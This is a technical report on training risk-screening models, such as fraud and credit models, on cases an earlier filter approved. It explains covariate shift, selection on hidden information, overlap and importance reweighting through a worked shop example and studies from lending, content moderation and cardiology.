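# Training a screening model on cases an earlier filter approved: covariate shift and its correction

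## How an earlier filter changes the data a new model learns from

A screening model estimates the risk that a case will turn out badly, such as a card payment being fraudulent or a loan applicant defaulting. An organisation trains the model on past cases whose results it knows. Usually an earlier filter, perhaps a list of rules or a human reviewer, had already determined which cases went ahead. The organisation cannot observe whether a blocked payment would have been fraudulent or a rejected applicant would have defaulted, so the new model learns only from the cases that passed. It may then have to assess every case that arrives.

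An online shop learns of payment fraud mainly from its own investigators and from the banks that issue the cards. Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com describe both channels in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021). An investigation takes minutes to days, and a notice from a card issuer can take weeks. When an automatic rule stops a payment, there is no transaction for a cardholder to dispute, so the shop never confirms its suspicion. The team therefore does not count such a payment as labelled. A later paper about the same company, *Challenging Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Tabular Transformers for Fraud Detection* (2024), notes that fraud research often overlooks the resulting bias, although real systems cannot avoid it.

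Lenders are in the same position. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. He could check the model's decision when it would have refused a loan the officers had approved, because the company knew whether the borrower repaid. He couldn't do this for applicants the model would have approved but the officers had refused, since they never received a loan to repay.

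Insurers' records lean towards suspicious cases, whereas a shop's lean towards harmless ones. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) points out that insurers establish fraud with high certainty only in claims they investigate. They commonly investigate the claims with the highest predicted risk and never those with the lowest. The mathematics below also applies to insurance if "approved" is replaced with "investigated".

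A payment's features are the facts on record about it at the time of the decision, such as the card's country and whether the customer has used the device before. The outcome, or label, is what the model has to predict, in this case whether the payment proves fraudulent. The old filter is the earlier system that divided payments into approved and blocked cases, which lenders call accepted and rejected. The screened population is all the cases the new model will have to judge once it is in use.

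### The selection formula

Let x stand for the features of a payment and y for its outcome, with y = 1 for fraud and y = 0 for an honest payment. Write p(x, y) for the share of the screened population that has features x and outcome y. The share that has this combination and also passes the old filter is p(x, y) × P(approved | x, y), where the upright bar means "given". The same share is also the overall approval rate times the share of the combination among approved cases, or P(approved) × p(x, y | approved). Equating the two expressions and dividing by the approval rate gives Bayes' rule for this situation:

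p(x, y | approved) = p(x, y) × P(approved | x, y) / P(approved)

So each combination of features and outcome turns up in the approved data in proportion to how common it is and how easily it passes. The divisor only makes the shares add up to one. Matthias Hein works from the same rule in his chapter of a collection that Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues edited in 2009, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. (Amos Storkey's chapter in the same book prints the formula without the divisor, so his shares add up to the approval rate.)

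The formula becomes more informative when one splits it into a part about features and a part about risk. Adding up over both outcomes gives the mix of features among approved cases:

p(x | approved) = p(x) × P(approved | x) / P(approved)

The term P(approved | x) is the approval probability, the chance that the old filter approves a case with features x. Kinds of payment with a low approval probability become scarce in the records. Dividing the first formula by this one leaves the risk for given features:

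P(y | x, approved) = P(y | x) × P(approved | x, y) / P(approved | x)

The fraction at the end determines what kind of problem the builder has. If fraudulent and honest payments with the same recorded features are equally likely to be approved, then P(approved | x, y) equals P(approved | x) and the fraction is one. The risk for given features is then the same among approved cases as in the whole population, and only the mix of features differs. This is called covariate shift, "covariate" being a statistical term for a feature. If fraudulent and honest payments with the same features pass at different rates, the fraction differs from one and the records show the wrong risk for that kind of payment, however many records there are. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) makes the general point that a model trained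 on observed outcomes estimates the risk for given features among cases the earlier decision-maker let through, which may differ from the risk among all cases with the same features.

Approval can depend on the outcome, even though the filter cannot see the future, because the filter may use information that the new model's data do not record. This report calls it hidden information. For example, a reviewer might block a payment after hearing hesitation on the telephone. The hesitation is related to fraud, but the payment record has no field for it.

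Selection based on information the new model lacks can distort what it learns, even if that information does not predict the outcome on its own. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, simulate a medical case in which a model must predict the volume of a tumour from a scan. The image value is the tumour volume plus the dose of contrast agent plus some noise. If researchers drop scans based on the image alone, the relation between image and volume stays the same among the scans they keep. If patients with a low dose are less likely to enter the data, the relation changes, although dose and volume are independent in the population. Of two scans with the same image value, the one with the higher dose will tend to show the smaller tumour, so a sample that over-represents high doses also over-represents small tumours at every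 image value. A payment filter can have the same effect if it used a field that the new model lacks, so a builder cannot dismiss that field just because it does not predict fraud on its own.

Covariate shift concerns whether the approved cases give the right risk for their kind. A separate matter is whether every kind has any approved cases. Overlap is the condition that every kind of case in the screened population had some chance of approval:

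P(approved | x) > 0 for every x that occurs in the screened population

Statisticians also call this condition positivity. Where it fails, there is a closed region, a kind of case that the old filter never approved, so its outcomes were never observed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the condition is rarely a reasonable assumption when the earlier decision was itself a prediction of the outcome, because the cases that seemed clearest to the decision-maker never enter the data. Their example is bail in New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If no such defendant is released, no amount of data on released defendants will show how those arrested for murder would have behaved. Hein's chapter also concludes, on mathematical grounds, that when the population includes kinds of cases that the training data lack, useful prediction needs a further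 assumption about how the two sets of data arose.

A filter that meets one of the two conditions tends to fall short on the other. A fixed rule that uses only recorded fields can depend on the outcome only through those fields, so it causes only covariate shift. But it approves each case with probability one or zero, so the data contains no outcomes for the kinds of cases it blocks. Human reviewers disagree with one another and make exceptions, which helps overlap, but they also act on what D'Amour calls "intangibles" that nobody writes down. A builder therefore has more reason to doubt overlap when a fixed rule produced the records, and more reason to doubt that approval depended only on recorded fields when human reviewers did.

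### Four groups of payments and three filters

In an invented example, a shop receives 100,000 payments and records two features of each: whether the card is from the shop's home country or a foreign one, and whether the device is known or new. These features divide the payments into four groups.

| Group | Card | Device | Payments | Fraud rate | Frauds |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | home | known | 80,000 | 0.1% | 80 |
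| B | home | new | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| C | foreign | known | 8,000 | 1% | 80 |
| D | foreign | new | 2,000 | 30% | 600 |
| All | | | 100,000 | 0.96% | 960 |

Group D has one payment in fifty and well over half of the fraud, so any sensible filter will be strict with it. The three versions of the old filter considered here differ only in how they treat D. All three approve every payment in A and a random half of the payments in B and in C. For simplicity, the approved half of each group contains exactly half of that group's frauds. Groups A, B and C therefore contribute 89,000 approved payments with 80 + 100 + 40 = 220 frauds under every version.

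The graded filter approves a random 5% of D, which is 100 payments, 30 of them fraudulent. The closed filter approves no payments in D. Under the informed filter, staff telephone cardholders in D and release 100 payments that the cardholders confirm. Three of these still turn out to be fraudulent. The shop keeps no record of the calls, so the new model's data contain only a foreign card, a new device and an approval.

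| Old filter | Approved in D | Frauds among them | Fraud rate in approved D | All approved | All frauds among them | Overall fraud rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Graded | 100 | 30 | 30% | 89,100 | 250 | 0.28% |
| Closed | 0 | 0 | unknown | 89,000 | 220 | 0.25% |
| Informed | 100 | 3 | 3% | 89,100 | 223 | 0.25% |

The fraud rate is 0.96% in the population, but only between a quarter and a third of that in the records. The three filters' records differ greatly within group D, which comparing only their overall fraud rates would miss because those rates are nearly the same.

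With the graded filter, every group keeps its true fraud rate among approved payments, from 0.1% in group A to 30% in group D. The overall rate falls only because the mix of groups changes. D shrinks from 2% of the population to about 0.11% of approved payments, while A grows from 80% to about 90%. This is covariate shift with overlap, the most favourable case, because the data are still correct for every group even though the builder has few examples from D. Reweighting, which gives more weight to approved cases that were less likely to be approved, is designed for this situation.

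The closed filter also leaves the fraud rates in A, B and C unchanged, but the approved records contain no outcomes for D. They are equally compatible with a fraud rate in D of zero or 100%, so any score a model gives D is extrapolated from the other groups. A smooth formula fitted to A, B and C will produce such a score without warning that no outcomes in D support it, and the resulting errors can be large.

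The informed filter is the awkward one. Of the 600 fraudulent payments in D it approved 3, or 0.5%. Of the 1,400 honest ones it approved 97, or about 6.9%. Its approval probability for the group as a whole is 100 in 2,000, or 5%, and the formula for risk then gives

30% × 0.5% / 5% = 3%

which is the rate in the table. The telephone calls did their job, and by doing it they made the most dangerous group in the population look only slightly worse than group B. Hein's chapter has a measure for this kind of distortion, the selection index. For given features one takes the approval rate of the bad cases minus that of the good ones, and divides by their sum. The index is zero under covariate shift and approaches minus one as approval comes to exclude the bad cases. For group D under the informed filter it is about −0.87.

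The shop could not compute that figure from its own records, however, because doing so requires the number of frauds among the blocked payments, which nobody observed. The features don't help either. The graded and the informed filter approve the same number of payments in every group, so their approved records have an identical mix of features, and so do their blocked records. The only visible difference is that the approved payments in D include 30 frauds under the graded filter and 3 under the informed one. A builder who sees 3 cannot tell from the records alone whether D is a fairly safe group or a dangerous one from which somebody picked the safe payments. The builder would need knowledge from outside the data, in this case that staff were making telephone calls, to suspect the second.

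### When the new model sits behind the old filter

The old filter causes no shift if it stays in place and the new model receives only the cases the filter approves, because the training data and the cases in use then both follow p(x, y | approved). In the example, the new model would screen payments with a fraud rate of 0.25% or 0.28%, the same as in its records. If the informed filter is still running, 3% is the right risk for a payment in D, because every such payment that reaches the model has been confirmed by telephone. Changing the figure to 30% would make the model overestimate the risk.

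This arrangement is common because large sites screen in stages. Tax and colleagues describe a shop where customers must log in before they pay, with one fraud model at login and another at payment. Fraudsters caught by the login model never reach the payment model. This causes no harm while the login model stays the same. Updating it changes the population that reaches the payment model, so records from before the update no longer match that population.

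Before judging the training data, a builder has to decide what will happen to the old filter. If the shop retires the graded filter, the new model also receives the 10,900 payments it would have refused. Of these, 710 are frauds, a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.28% in the records. Keeping the filter but letting the new model overrule some of its refusals brings the problem back for those payments. A model that may only add refusals avoids this problem because the earlier system approved every case it judges and the outcome is on record, as D'Amour found with the loan officers.

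Replacing the filter also restarts the cycle, because the cases the new model refuses will be missing from its successor's training data. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulates this in an experiment with fraud models over four rounds of training and evaluation, each a month after the last. The labels are correct at the start, but some are wrong from then on because nobody verifies the cases that a model has classified as fraud.

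### One problem under several names

Several fields met this problem separately and use different terms for it. Econometricians call it sample selection, following work such as Heckman (1979), *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, which applied a correction to a model of women's labour supply. Credit scorers use "reject inference" for estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid. A recent example, *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), assigns labels to some rejected applicants and adds them to the training data. In machine learning, the usual reference for covariate shift is Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The term "selective labels", for outcomes that exist only where an earlier decision let the case through, comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg et al., 2017), which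 deals with judges and bail. "Sample selection bias" has more than one meaning. Hein and De-Arteaga et al. use it for any selection that makes the training data differ from the population, with covariate shift as one special case. Storkey and Dockès et al. reserve it for selection that still depends on the outcome once the features are known, so in their usage the graded filter causes covariate shift and only the informed filter causes sample selection bias. A method described as correcting "sample selection bias" may therefore handle both filters or only the graded one, which is easier to tell from its stated assumptions than from its title.

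## Which errors the filter causes and how to recognise them

Suppose the shop replaces its old filter with a new model that blocks every payment with an estimated fraud risk of 20% or more. If its estimates matched the true rates, the model would block group D and release everything else. This would stop 600 of the 960 frauds but also block 1,400 honest payments. Whether the model does this depends on what it learned about D.

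### A model too simple for the truth

Under the graded filter, every group has approved payments and those payments show the right fraud rates. A flexible model, meaning one that can give each combination of features its own risk, will learn those rates if it has enough data. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof. Write p for the true probability of an outcome and q for the probability under any other model. For payments with given features x, the true probabilities do at least as well on average:

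E[log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)] ≥ 0 for every x

Because this holds for each x separately, it also holds for an average over any mix of x. The best model for the approved payments is therefore also the best for the whole population, provided that the builder's type of model can express the true fraud rate at each x. The builder also needs enough data. The graded filter leaves 100 payments in D, 30 of them fraudulent, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 21% to 40%.

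The proof fails when the model is too simple. Screening often uses logistic regression with additive effects, which models the odds of fraud (the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud). It starts from the odds for a basic case and multiplies them by a fixed factor for each risky feature, so the effects add on a logarithmic scale. In the shop's data, a new device multiplies the odds of fraud by about 20 among home cards and by about 42 among foreign ones. The model has only one factor for both, so the fitted value is a compromise between them.

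The compromise depends on where the data are. The model gives D a risk of about 22.5% when fitted to the 89,100 payments that the graded filter approved, but would give it about 29% if the shop knew the outcomes of all 100,000 payments and could fit the model to them. D makes up only 0.11% of the approved payments, so a poor fit there adds little to the model's total error. The fit to all payments gets D nearly right but, as a trade-off, gives group A a risk of 0.07% instead of 0.1%. At a threshold of 20% both versions block D, but at 25% the version trained on approved payments would release it.

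Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* shows that, for large samples, weighting all training cases equally is best if the model can represent the true relationship between features and outcome. If it can't, the best weight for each case is the ratio of how common its features are in the population to how common they are in the training data. For samples of moderate size, the best weights then lie between equal weights and this ratio.

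### Extrapolation into a closed region

The closed filter approved nothing in D, so a model trained on its records has to work out D's risk from the other three groups. Additive logistic regression does it like this:

- odds in A: 0.1% / 99.9% = 1/999
- odds in B: 2% / 98% = 1/49, so a new device multiplies the odds by 999/49 ≈ 20.4
- odds in C: 1% / 99% = 1/99, so a foreign card multiplies the odds by 999/99 ≈ 10.1
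- estimated odds in D: 1/999 × 20.4 × 10.1 ≈ 0.206
- estimated risk in D: 0.206 / 1.206 ≈ 17%

The true odds in D are 30% / 70%, or about 0.43, which is twice the estimate. A foreign card and a new device together are riskier than their separate effects suggest, and no payment in the records has both.

Other models do worse on the same data. A model that adds risks instead of multiplying odds predicts a fraud rate of 0.1% + 1.9% + 0.9% = 2.9% for D. A decision tree, which splits payments by one feature at a time, predicts 2% for D (the rate in group B) if it splits by device first, and 1% (the rate in group C) if it splits by card first. All these models reproduce the fraud rates in A, B and C exactly, so we cannot choose between them by testing on approved payments. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) states more generally that, without overlap,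 learning typically needs strong assumptions about the form of the relationship to justify extrapolation.

A builder can use disagreement between models as a warning. If several types of model agree on the approved cases but score some group of blocked cases very differently, those scores come from the form of each model rather than from evidence. Agreement on blocked cases is less informative, because the models may share the same wrong assumption.

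### Dangerous features that appear only in cleared cases

Under the informed filter, the records include payments with a foreign card and a new device only if the cardholder confirmed them by telephone, so a flexible model learns a misleading fraud rate of 3%. The blocked payments in D have a fraud rate of 597 in 1,900, or 31%, and the new model will have to screen such payments once the calls stop.

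More data would not help, because ten times as many payments would only make the builder more certain of the 3%. A more flexible model would not help either. Additive logistic regression would put D at about 12%, which is nearer the truth only because the model is too rigid to fit the misleading records. Under the graded filter, more flexibility did correct the error, so a builder who doesn't know which filter produced the records can't tell whether a more flexible model would help.

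With a blocking threshold of 20%, the logistic regression trained behind the closed filter and the flexible model trained behind the informed one both release all 2,000 payments in D, including 600 frauds. No other group comes near 20%, so neither model blocks any payments. Each lets through 960 frauds, compared with 220 and 223 under the old filters. Both models would still pass a check on approved payments held out from training, because their predicted rates match the observed rates in every group with approved payments.

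### Fixed thresholds and human reviewers

Ideally, the old filter used only recorded features and gave every kind of case some chance of approval. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires both conditions to obtain a single answer about how well prediction policies could perform. Where a decision-maker such as a judge knew more than the records show, its results only narrow down the answer.

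Ordinary filters seldom meet both conditions. A fixed threshold on recorded features rules out hidden information, but no case beyond it is ever approved. *Notes on causal inference with No Overlap*, a set of study notes, describes this as a regression discontinuity design, a method that uses cases close to a cut-off to draw conclusions at the cut-off itself. The shop could reasonably assume that payments just over the threshold resemble those just under it, but this tells it little about payments far beyond, where most of the fraud may be. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) cites an earlier result that a deterministic policy of this kind may keep later policies from being as good as they could be.

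Human reviewers make exceptions, so they leave fewer regions without approved cases, but the records may not include their reasons. Nguyen (2016), in *Reject inference in application scorecards*, explains that in lending, human judgement adds information about future default, so accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded data no longer have the same risk.

However, reviewers do not always preserve overlap. De-Arteaga and colleagues pointed out that cases all reviewers find clear can still be missing from the training data. Reviewers may therefore cause both problems at once, by unanimously refusing the plainest cases and deciding the doubtful ones on hidden information. *Leveraging Expert Consistency* proposes that a model learn from the reviewers' agreement where outcomes are missing, which is possible because the organisation has their decisions for every case. How far this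 helps depends on whether the reviewers were right when they agreed.

Many filters combine thresholds with human judgement. Tax and colleagues describe a system that uses both model scores and rules written by fraud investigators to decide whether to let a request through, ask the user for additional verification, block the request or send it to an investigator. In such a system, the payments with the highest scores may have no outcomes at all, while those in the middle have outcomes that depend on what an investigator or a verification step found. The builder therefore has to examine each range of scores separately instead of judging the data set as a whole.

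One solution is random release, in which the shop lets through a randomly chosen share of the payments it would otherwise block and records the probability it used. This creates overlap between approved and blocked payments, and the choice of exceptions doesn't depend on hidden information.

### Damage in lending, moderation and medicine

To measure directly the errors that the filter causes, a researcher needs outcomes for cases it would have rejected. Few organisations have these outcomes, although the lender in *Fighting Sampling Bias* obtained some by approving applicants at random. Most studies use a substitute for the missing outcomes, so the reliability of their results depends on how accurate the substitute is.

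In lending, the damage depends on how the score is used. In *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, Barakova, Glennon and Palvia studied a nationally representative sample of credit bureau records. Ignoring rejected applicants significantly affected forecast accuracy (how well predicted default rates matched actual ones) but had little effect on ranking (how well the score separated good applicants from bad). They also found that checking a score on accepted applicants alone can give misleading results. Thomas, Banasik and Crook (2003) had earlier compared a model built on accepted applicants with one built on a sample of all applicants, and reported only a minimal difference in classification accuracy at the old model's cut-offs.

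The shop's example shows that a model can rank cases correctly even when its predicted probabilities are wrong. The groups, from lowest to highest true risk, are A, C, B and D. The logistic regression trained behind the closed filter ranks them in that order, and so does the flexible model trained behind the informed filter, which predicts 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 3%. If the shop blocked the riskiest 2% of payments instead of those above a 20% risk, both models would block exactly group D. An organisation that has a fixed number of cases to refuse or investigate may therefore be harmed much less than one that acts on the predicted probability. But the ranking can also be wrong. If the telephone calls had let through one fraud in 100 instead of three, D would have ranked below B.

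Nguyen also reports a significant effect on forecast accuracy for a French consumer lender. This evidence is weaker because the lender had no repayment records for the applicants it rejected, so a change in the forecasts doesn't show which were more accurate.

Content moderation gives an example of the opposite mistake, a model that refuses too much. Researchers who build automatic moderation tools usually know which comments moderators removed but not which ones they reviewed and approved. They therefore train on removed comments against whatever is still online, most of which no moderator ever looked at. *On Positive Moderation Decisions* (Samory, 2021) compared all three kinds of comment, using published moderation logs from 49 Reddit communities. Approved comments were often heated or rude and resembled removed ones in many respects, while unreviewed comments looked plainly harmless.

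For each community he trained a simple classifier on word frequencies, using equal numbers of removed and never-reviewed comments. Its median accuracy was 74% on new comments of the same two kinds, but fell to 58% when it had to separate removed comments from approved ones, which is the decision moderators face. It correctly classified only 46% of the approved comments, fewer than the half expected from guessing. A classifier trained on removed and approved comments reached only 66% on this task, so on these medians about half of the 16-point loss comes from the difficulty of the task and half from the unsuitable training data.

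Samory also tried to replace the missing approvals with better-chosen comments. Training on never-reviewed comments that had the worst scores from other users raised the share of approved comments the model recognised from 46% to 54%, but accuracy rose only from 58% to 59%. These figures may not carry over to other sites, because the communities had volunteered for open logs and the standard of correctness was the moderators' own decision. The mechanism probably does carry over, since a payment model whose honest examples all look unsuspicious has no way to learn that a suspicious-looking payment can be honest.

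The most severe damage appears in a medical study. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examined models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG) to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm the condition with an invasive catheter test. They choose whom to test partly on symptoms and blood results, which an ECG model doesn't have.

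The data came from the emergency department of an urban teaching hospital. In 2,437 visits the patient had the catheter test within ten days, and in 65,854 the patient had neither that nor a stress test. The researchers trained three ECG models on the tested patients to predict whether doctors later restored blood flow with a stent or bypass. They measured how well each model ranked patients by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. Among tested patients, the three models had AUROCs between 0.740 and 0.770.

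Untested patients had no such outcome, so the researchers substituted major cardiac events within 30 days. The three models scored between 0.381 and 0.478 on this measure. All three tended to rank patients the wrong way round, placing those with fewer events higher.

Using 30-day events as the substitute outcome could distort the results, since a missed heart condition need not cause an event within 30 days and an event can have other causes. A second experiment partly addresses this concern. It used models trained on 13,589 patients from a hospital in Chongqing, all of whom had undergone the invasive test, and applied them to the same untested patients. Models for three types of heart attack scored between 0.680 and 0.709 against the same 30-day events, so an ECG can predict the substitute reasonably well. A model for unstable angina, which may leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310. Of the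 tenth of patients it rated lowest, 34.3% had an event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated highest. But this model also scored below chance, at 0.402, for the same events among tested patients, so the move from tested to untested patients cannot explain the whole reversal. Some of it probably comes from the choice of unstable angina as the target.

The proposed mechanism is that a patient with a normal ECG usually gets the invasive test only if something else is alarming, such as severe chest pain. Among tested patients, a normal ECG thus becomes a sign of disease. This is the reverse of the informed filter's effect in the shop, where dangerous features came to look safe because they appeared only in cleared cases.

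Schubert and colleagues reproduced the reversal in a simulation where they knew every probability. A hidden sign appeared in 90% of simulated patients whose disease the ECG could not show, and in 10% of the others. Doctors tested 90% of patients with the sign, and tested the rest at a rate that rose from 5% to 90% as the ECG looked worse. When the ECG could not show the disease in 70% of the patients who had it, a score that was exactly right for tested patients had an AUROC of 0.38 among untested ones. Neither selective testing nor undetectable disease alone caused the reversal.

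They then tried to repair the model by reweighting. Weights based on the ECG alone left the AUROC at 0.378, the same as without weights. Weights that also used the hidden sign raised it to 0.638, although the model still received only the ECG. A builder can therefore estimate approval probabilities carefully from recorded features, apply them correctly and still fail to improve the model, so it is worth finding out how the old filter worked before choosing a method.

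### Auditing the old filter

The audit begins by defining which cases the new model will screen, because cases that never reach it don't need a correction. Nguyen's study, for example, left out applications the lender had refused under a strict policy rule still in force, but kept those refused under a strict rule since abandoned and those where staff had overridden a softer rule. Repayment was known for 56,016 of the remaining 198,587 applications (28%). If the shop plans to keep refusing cards that banks have reported stolen, it can likewise leave out those payments.

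Next, the builder collects every version of the filter that was in force while the records accumulated, with dates. This includes thresholds, rules, earlier models, any screening at a previous stage and all manual overrides. It also helps to know which decisions a person made. Samory had to work this out for Reddit, where bots do some of the moderating. He started from a list of known bots and added accounts that had "bot" in their names, acted in suspicious volume or took successive actions less than a second apart. After a manual check, he had 438 automatic moderators. He discarded comments that had received contradictory decisions, including some where a person had overruled a bot. In an audit, these comments are worth keeping because they show where people departed from the rules.

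The builder then checks whether the organisation stored the features of blocked cases as they stood at the time of the decision. Without them, nobody can tell what kinds of cases are missing, or how many. Some organisations keep them. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) uses 256,173 reader comments from a large German newspaper whose staff check every comment before publication. The data include the text, time and decision for the 16,850 comments the staff rejected. But Reddit's moderation log covers only the past 90 days, so Samory had to collect his data as it appeared, over more than two years.

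The builder can try to reproduce the old filter's approvals from recorded features. If the filter's rules and inputs are still available, the simplest way is to rerun it on the old cases. Otherwise, the builder fits a model that predicts approval from both approved and blocked cases. This doesn't require knowing how the cases turned out, only whether each was approved, which the organisation already knows.

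Next, for each band of the old filter's score, the builder counts the cases that arrived, those that passed, the passed cases with a known outcome, and those that turned out badly. There can be far fewer known outcomes than approvals, because a notice of fraud may take weeks to arrive. A band with no approvals is a closed region. A band with a handful of approvals is only slightly more informative. Even if approval was random, ruling out a true fraud rate of 20% with 95% confidence takes 14 approved payments with no fraud. The builder should repeat the count for important combinations of features, since a band with many approvals can still contain a kind of case that never passed. The records of the American lender LendingClub also have closed regions.

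Last, the builder looks for decisions that the rebuilt filter does not reproduce. If the original filter was purely automatic, every decision should be reproducible, so any mismatch points to a missing rule, a missing version or a person's decision. Approvals that remain unpredictable may be due to harmless chance or hidden information, and the builder can only tell which by finding out how the approvals were made. Under the graded filter, the shop could find a random draw in the program, and under the informed one, a member of staff would mention the telephone calls. The natural sources are case notes, call lists, requests for verification and the reviewers themselves.

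Outcomes can also provide a clue. In the informed records, an additive logistic regression fitted to groups A, B and C predicts a risk of about 17% for D, but the observed rate among approved payments in D is 3%. When a filter refused nearly all cases of some kind and the few it approved did much better than similar cases would suggest, someone may have picked those few. D could really be that safe, but the gap is a good reason to ask how its payments were approved.

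The findings determine which corrections are worth trying, and different parts of the same data set may belong in different rows.

| Finding | What the approved cases can show | Usable correction |
|---|---|---|
| The old filter will stay in place, unchanged, ahead of the new model | The right risk for every case the model will judge | None needed |
| Approvals in every band, explained by recorded features or a recorded random draw | The right risk for each kind of case, in the wrong mix | A flexible model, or reweighting if the model is simple |
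| The same, but with very few approvals in some bands | The right risk, imprecisely | Cautious reweighting, and more outcomes through random release |
| A closed region, with the features of blocked cases on record | How many cases are missing and of what kind, but not their risk | Outcomes from another source or random release; until then, the old rule for that region |
| A closed region, with no features on record | Nothing about the missing cases | Store the features of blocked cases from now on, and keep the old rule meanwhile |
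| Unexplained decisions whose reasons the organisation can recover | The right risk, once the approval probabilities include those reasons | Reweighting with the recovered information, provided there is overlap |
| Unexplained decisions whose reasons are lost | The risk among cases somebody chose to approve | Methods that make explicit assumptions about the hidden information, or random release |

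## Reweighting the approved cases

The graded filter distorted only the mix of groups, which reweighting corrects by counting some approved payments several times. The filter approved everything in group A, half of B and C, and one payment in twenty in D, so an approved payment counts once in A, twice in B and C, and twenty times in D. The frauds then add up to

80 × 1 + 100 × 2 + 40 × 2 + 30 × 20 = 960

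which is the true number, although the shop's records contain only 250 of them.

### Why the weights recover the population's average loss

Training a model means minimising its average loss, a number that grows with the gap between prediction and outcome. Write ℓ(x, y) for the loss of some model on a payment with features x and outcome y. The builder wants a low average over the whole screened population:

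Σ p(x, y) × ℓ(x, y)

where the sum runs over all combinations of features and outcomes. The shop can only take averages over approved payments. If it gives each of them a weight w(x), the selection formula turns the weighted average into

Σ p(x, y) × P(approved | x, y) / P(approved) × w(x) × ℓ(x, y)

Now let the weight be w(x) = P(approved) / P(approved | x). The overall approval rate cancels, which leaves

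Σ p(x, y) × [P(approved | x, y) / P(approved | x)] × ℓ(x, y)

If the old filter used no hidden information, the fraction in brackets is one, and the sum is the population's average loss. Otherwise, the fraction stays in the formula and distorts the result.

The proof requires overlap, meaning that P(approved | x) is above zero, because it divides by that probability. In a closed region, where the filter approves no payments, this would mean dividing by zero. The region also has no approved payments to weight, so the sum leaves it out.

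*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) presents this result as a theorem by Zadrozny (2004). The factor P(approved) is the same for every case, so it doesn't affect which model comes out best. Dropping it gives the simpler weight 1 / P(approved | x), and these weights usefully add up to roughly the number of cases that arrived. With the factor included, the weight equals the density ratio p(x) / p(x | approved), which Shimodaira recommended for models too simple to represent the true relationship.

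The additive logistic regression from the previous section is such a model. It gave D a risk of 22.5% when trained on the graded filter's approved payments without weights. With the weights 1, 2, 2 and 20, it gives about 29%, the same as if it had been trained on all 100,000 outcomes. The identity also holds for quantities other than a training loss, so the same weights can correct a count of frauds or an error rate measured on held-out payments.

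### Obtaining the weights

The best source for the weights is a log of the approval probabilities. If the graded filter's program draws a random number to decide which payments in D to approve, it can store the 5% approval probability with each decision. The weight is then exact, and no model is needed to estimate it. Kimura and Hino describe the same arrangement in active learning, where an algorithm randomly selects cases to be labelled and weights each by one over the probability it used. Deliberately releasing blocked payments also produces such a log. Few older filters kept one, and under a fixed rule every recorded probability would be zero or one.

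Without a log, the builder can estimate P(approved | x) with a classifier that separates approved from blocked cases by their features, as in the audit. This suits most screening data because ordinary classifiers can handle large data sets and a mixture of amounts, dates and categories. Credit scorers call one form of this method augmentation. They sort all applicants into bands by their chance of acceptance and weight the accepted applicants in each band by the number who applied divided by the number accepted. Researchers have also combined these weights with Heckman's model.

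The classifier must be flexible enough to describe the filter. Suppose the shop fits an additive logistic regression to the graded filter's decisions. The filter approved everything in A, so the model fits very high odds of approval there. Because its effects are additive, the high odds in A force the odds in D far down. The fitted approval probability in D is about 0.13% instead of 5%, so each approved payment gets a weight of about 750. The 30 approved frauds in D then count as more than 22,000, although the group has only 2,000 payments. A model with an extra term for the combination of foreign card and new device gets the 5% right.

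Such errors are easy to catch by checking that, for each important kind of case, the weights of the approved cases add up to the number of arrivals. In D, the weights should total about 2,000, but with the additive model they total about 75,000.

The right weight also depends on which cases the new model will screen. *A Semi-supervised CART Model for Covariate Shift* (Cai, Klausch and van de Wiel, 2024) distinguishes weights for the whole population from weights for a separate target group, which are odds. If the shop wanted a model only to re-screen the payments its old filter had blocked, the weight would be P(blocked | x) / P(approved | x). This weight is 0 in A, 1 in B and C, and 19 in D. The weighted frauds then total 100 + 40 + 570 = 710, which is the true number among blocked payments.

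Odds are also the correct weights when the builder has a sample of everything that arrived but no record of which cases the filter blocked. The classifier then separates approved cases from that sample, and the odds that a case belongs to the sample are proportional to the density ratio. Using one over the classifier's probability that a case came from the approved set would give the wrong weights here.

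Kernel mean matching, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2006, doesn't estimate approval at all. It looks for weights that make the approved cases resemble the population. Matching the average of each feature would not be enough. In the shop's data, the builder could get the right shares of foreign cards and of new devices by counting groups B and C more often, without ever correcting D. The method therefore matches the averages of a very large family of functions at once. Write φ(x) for the values of all these functions at x. The weights minimise

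‖ average over approved cases of w(x) φ(x) − average over the population of φ(x) ‖²

A kernel, a formula for how similar two cases are, makes it possible to compute this distance without listing the functions. Kimura and Hino explain that with the commonly used Gaussian kernel, the method matches all moments of the two distributions (their averages, spreads and so on).

The method needs only the features of the approved cases and of a sample from the population. But Cai and colleagues point out that standard kernels assume continuous features, so categories such as a card's country are difficult to handle, and that many features make the method slow and memory-intensive. Having many cases is also a problem, because a full table of similarities between the 89,100 approved payments would have almost 8 billion entries. The method is better suited to a few thousand cases with numerical measurements.

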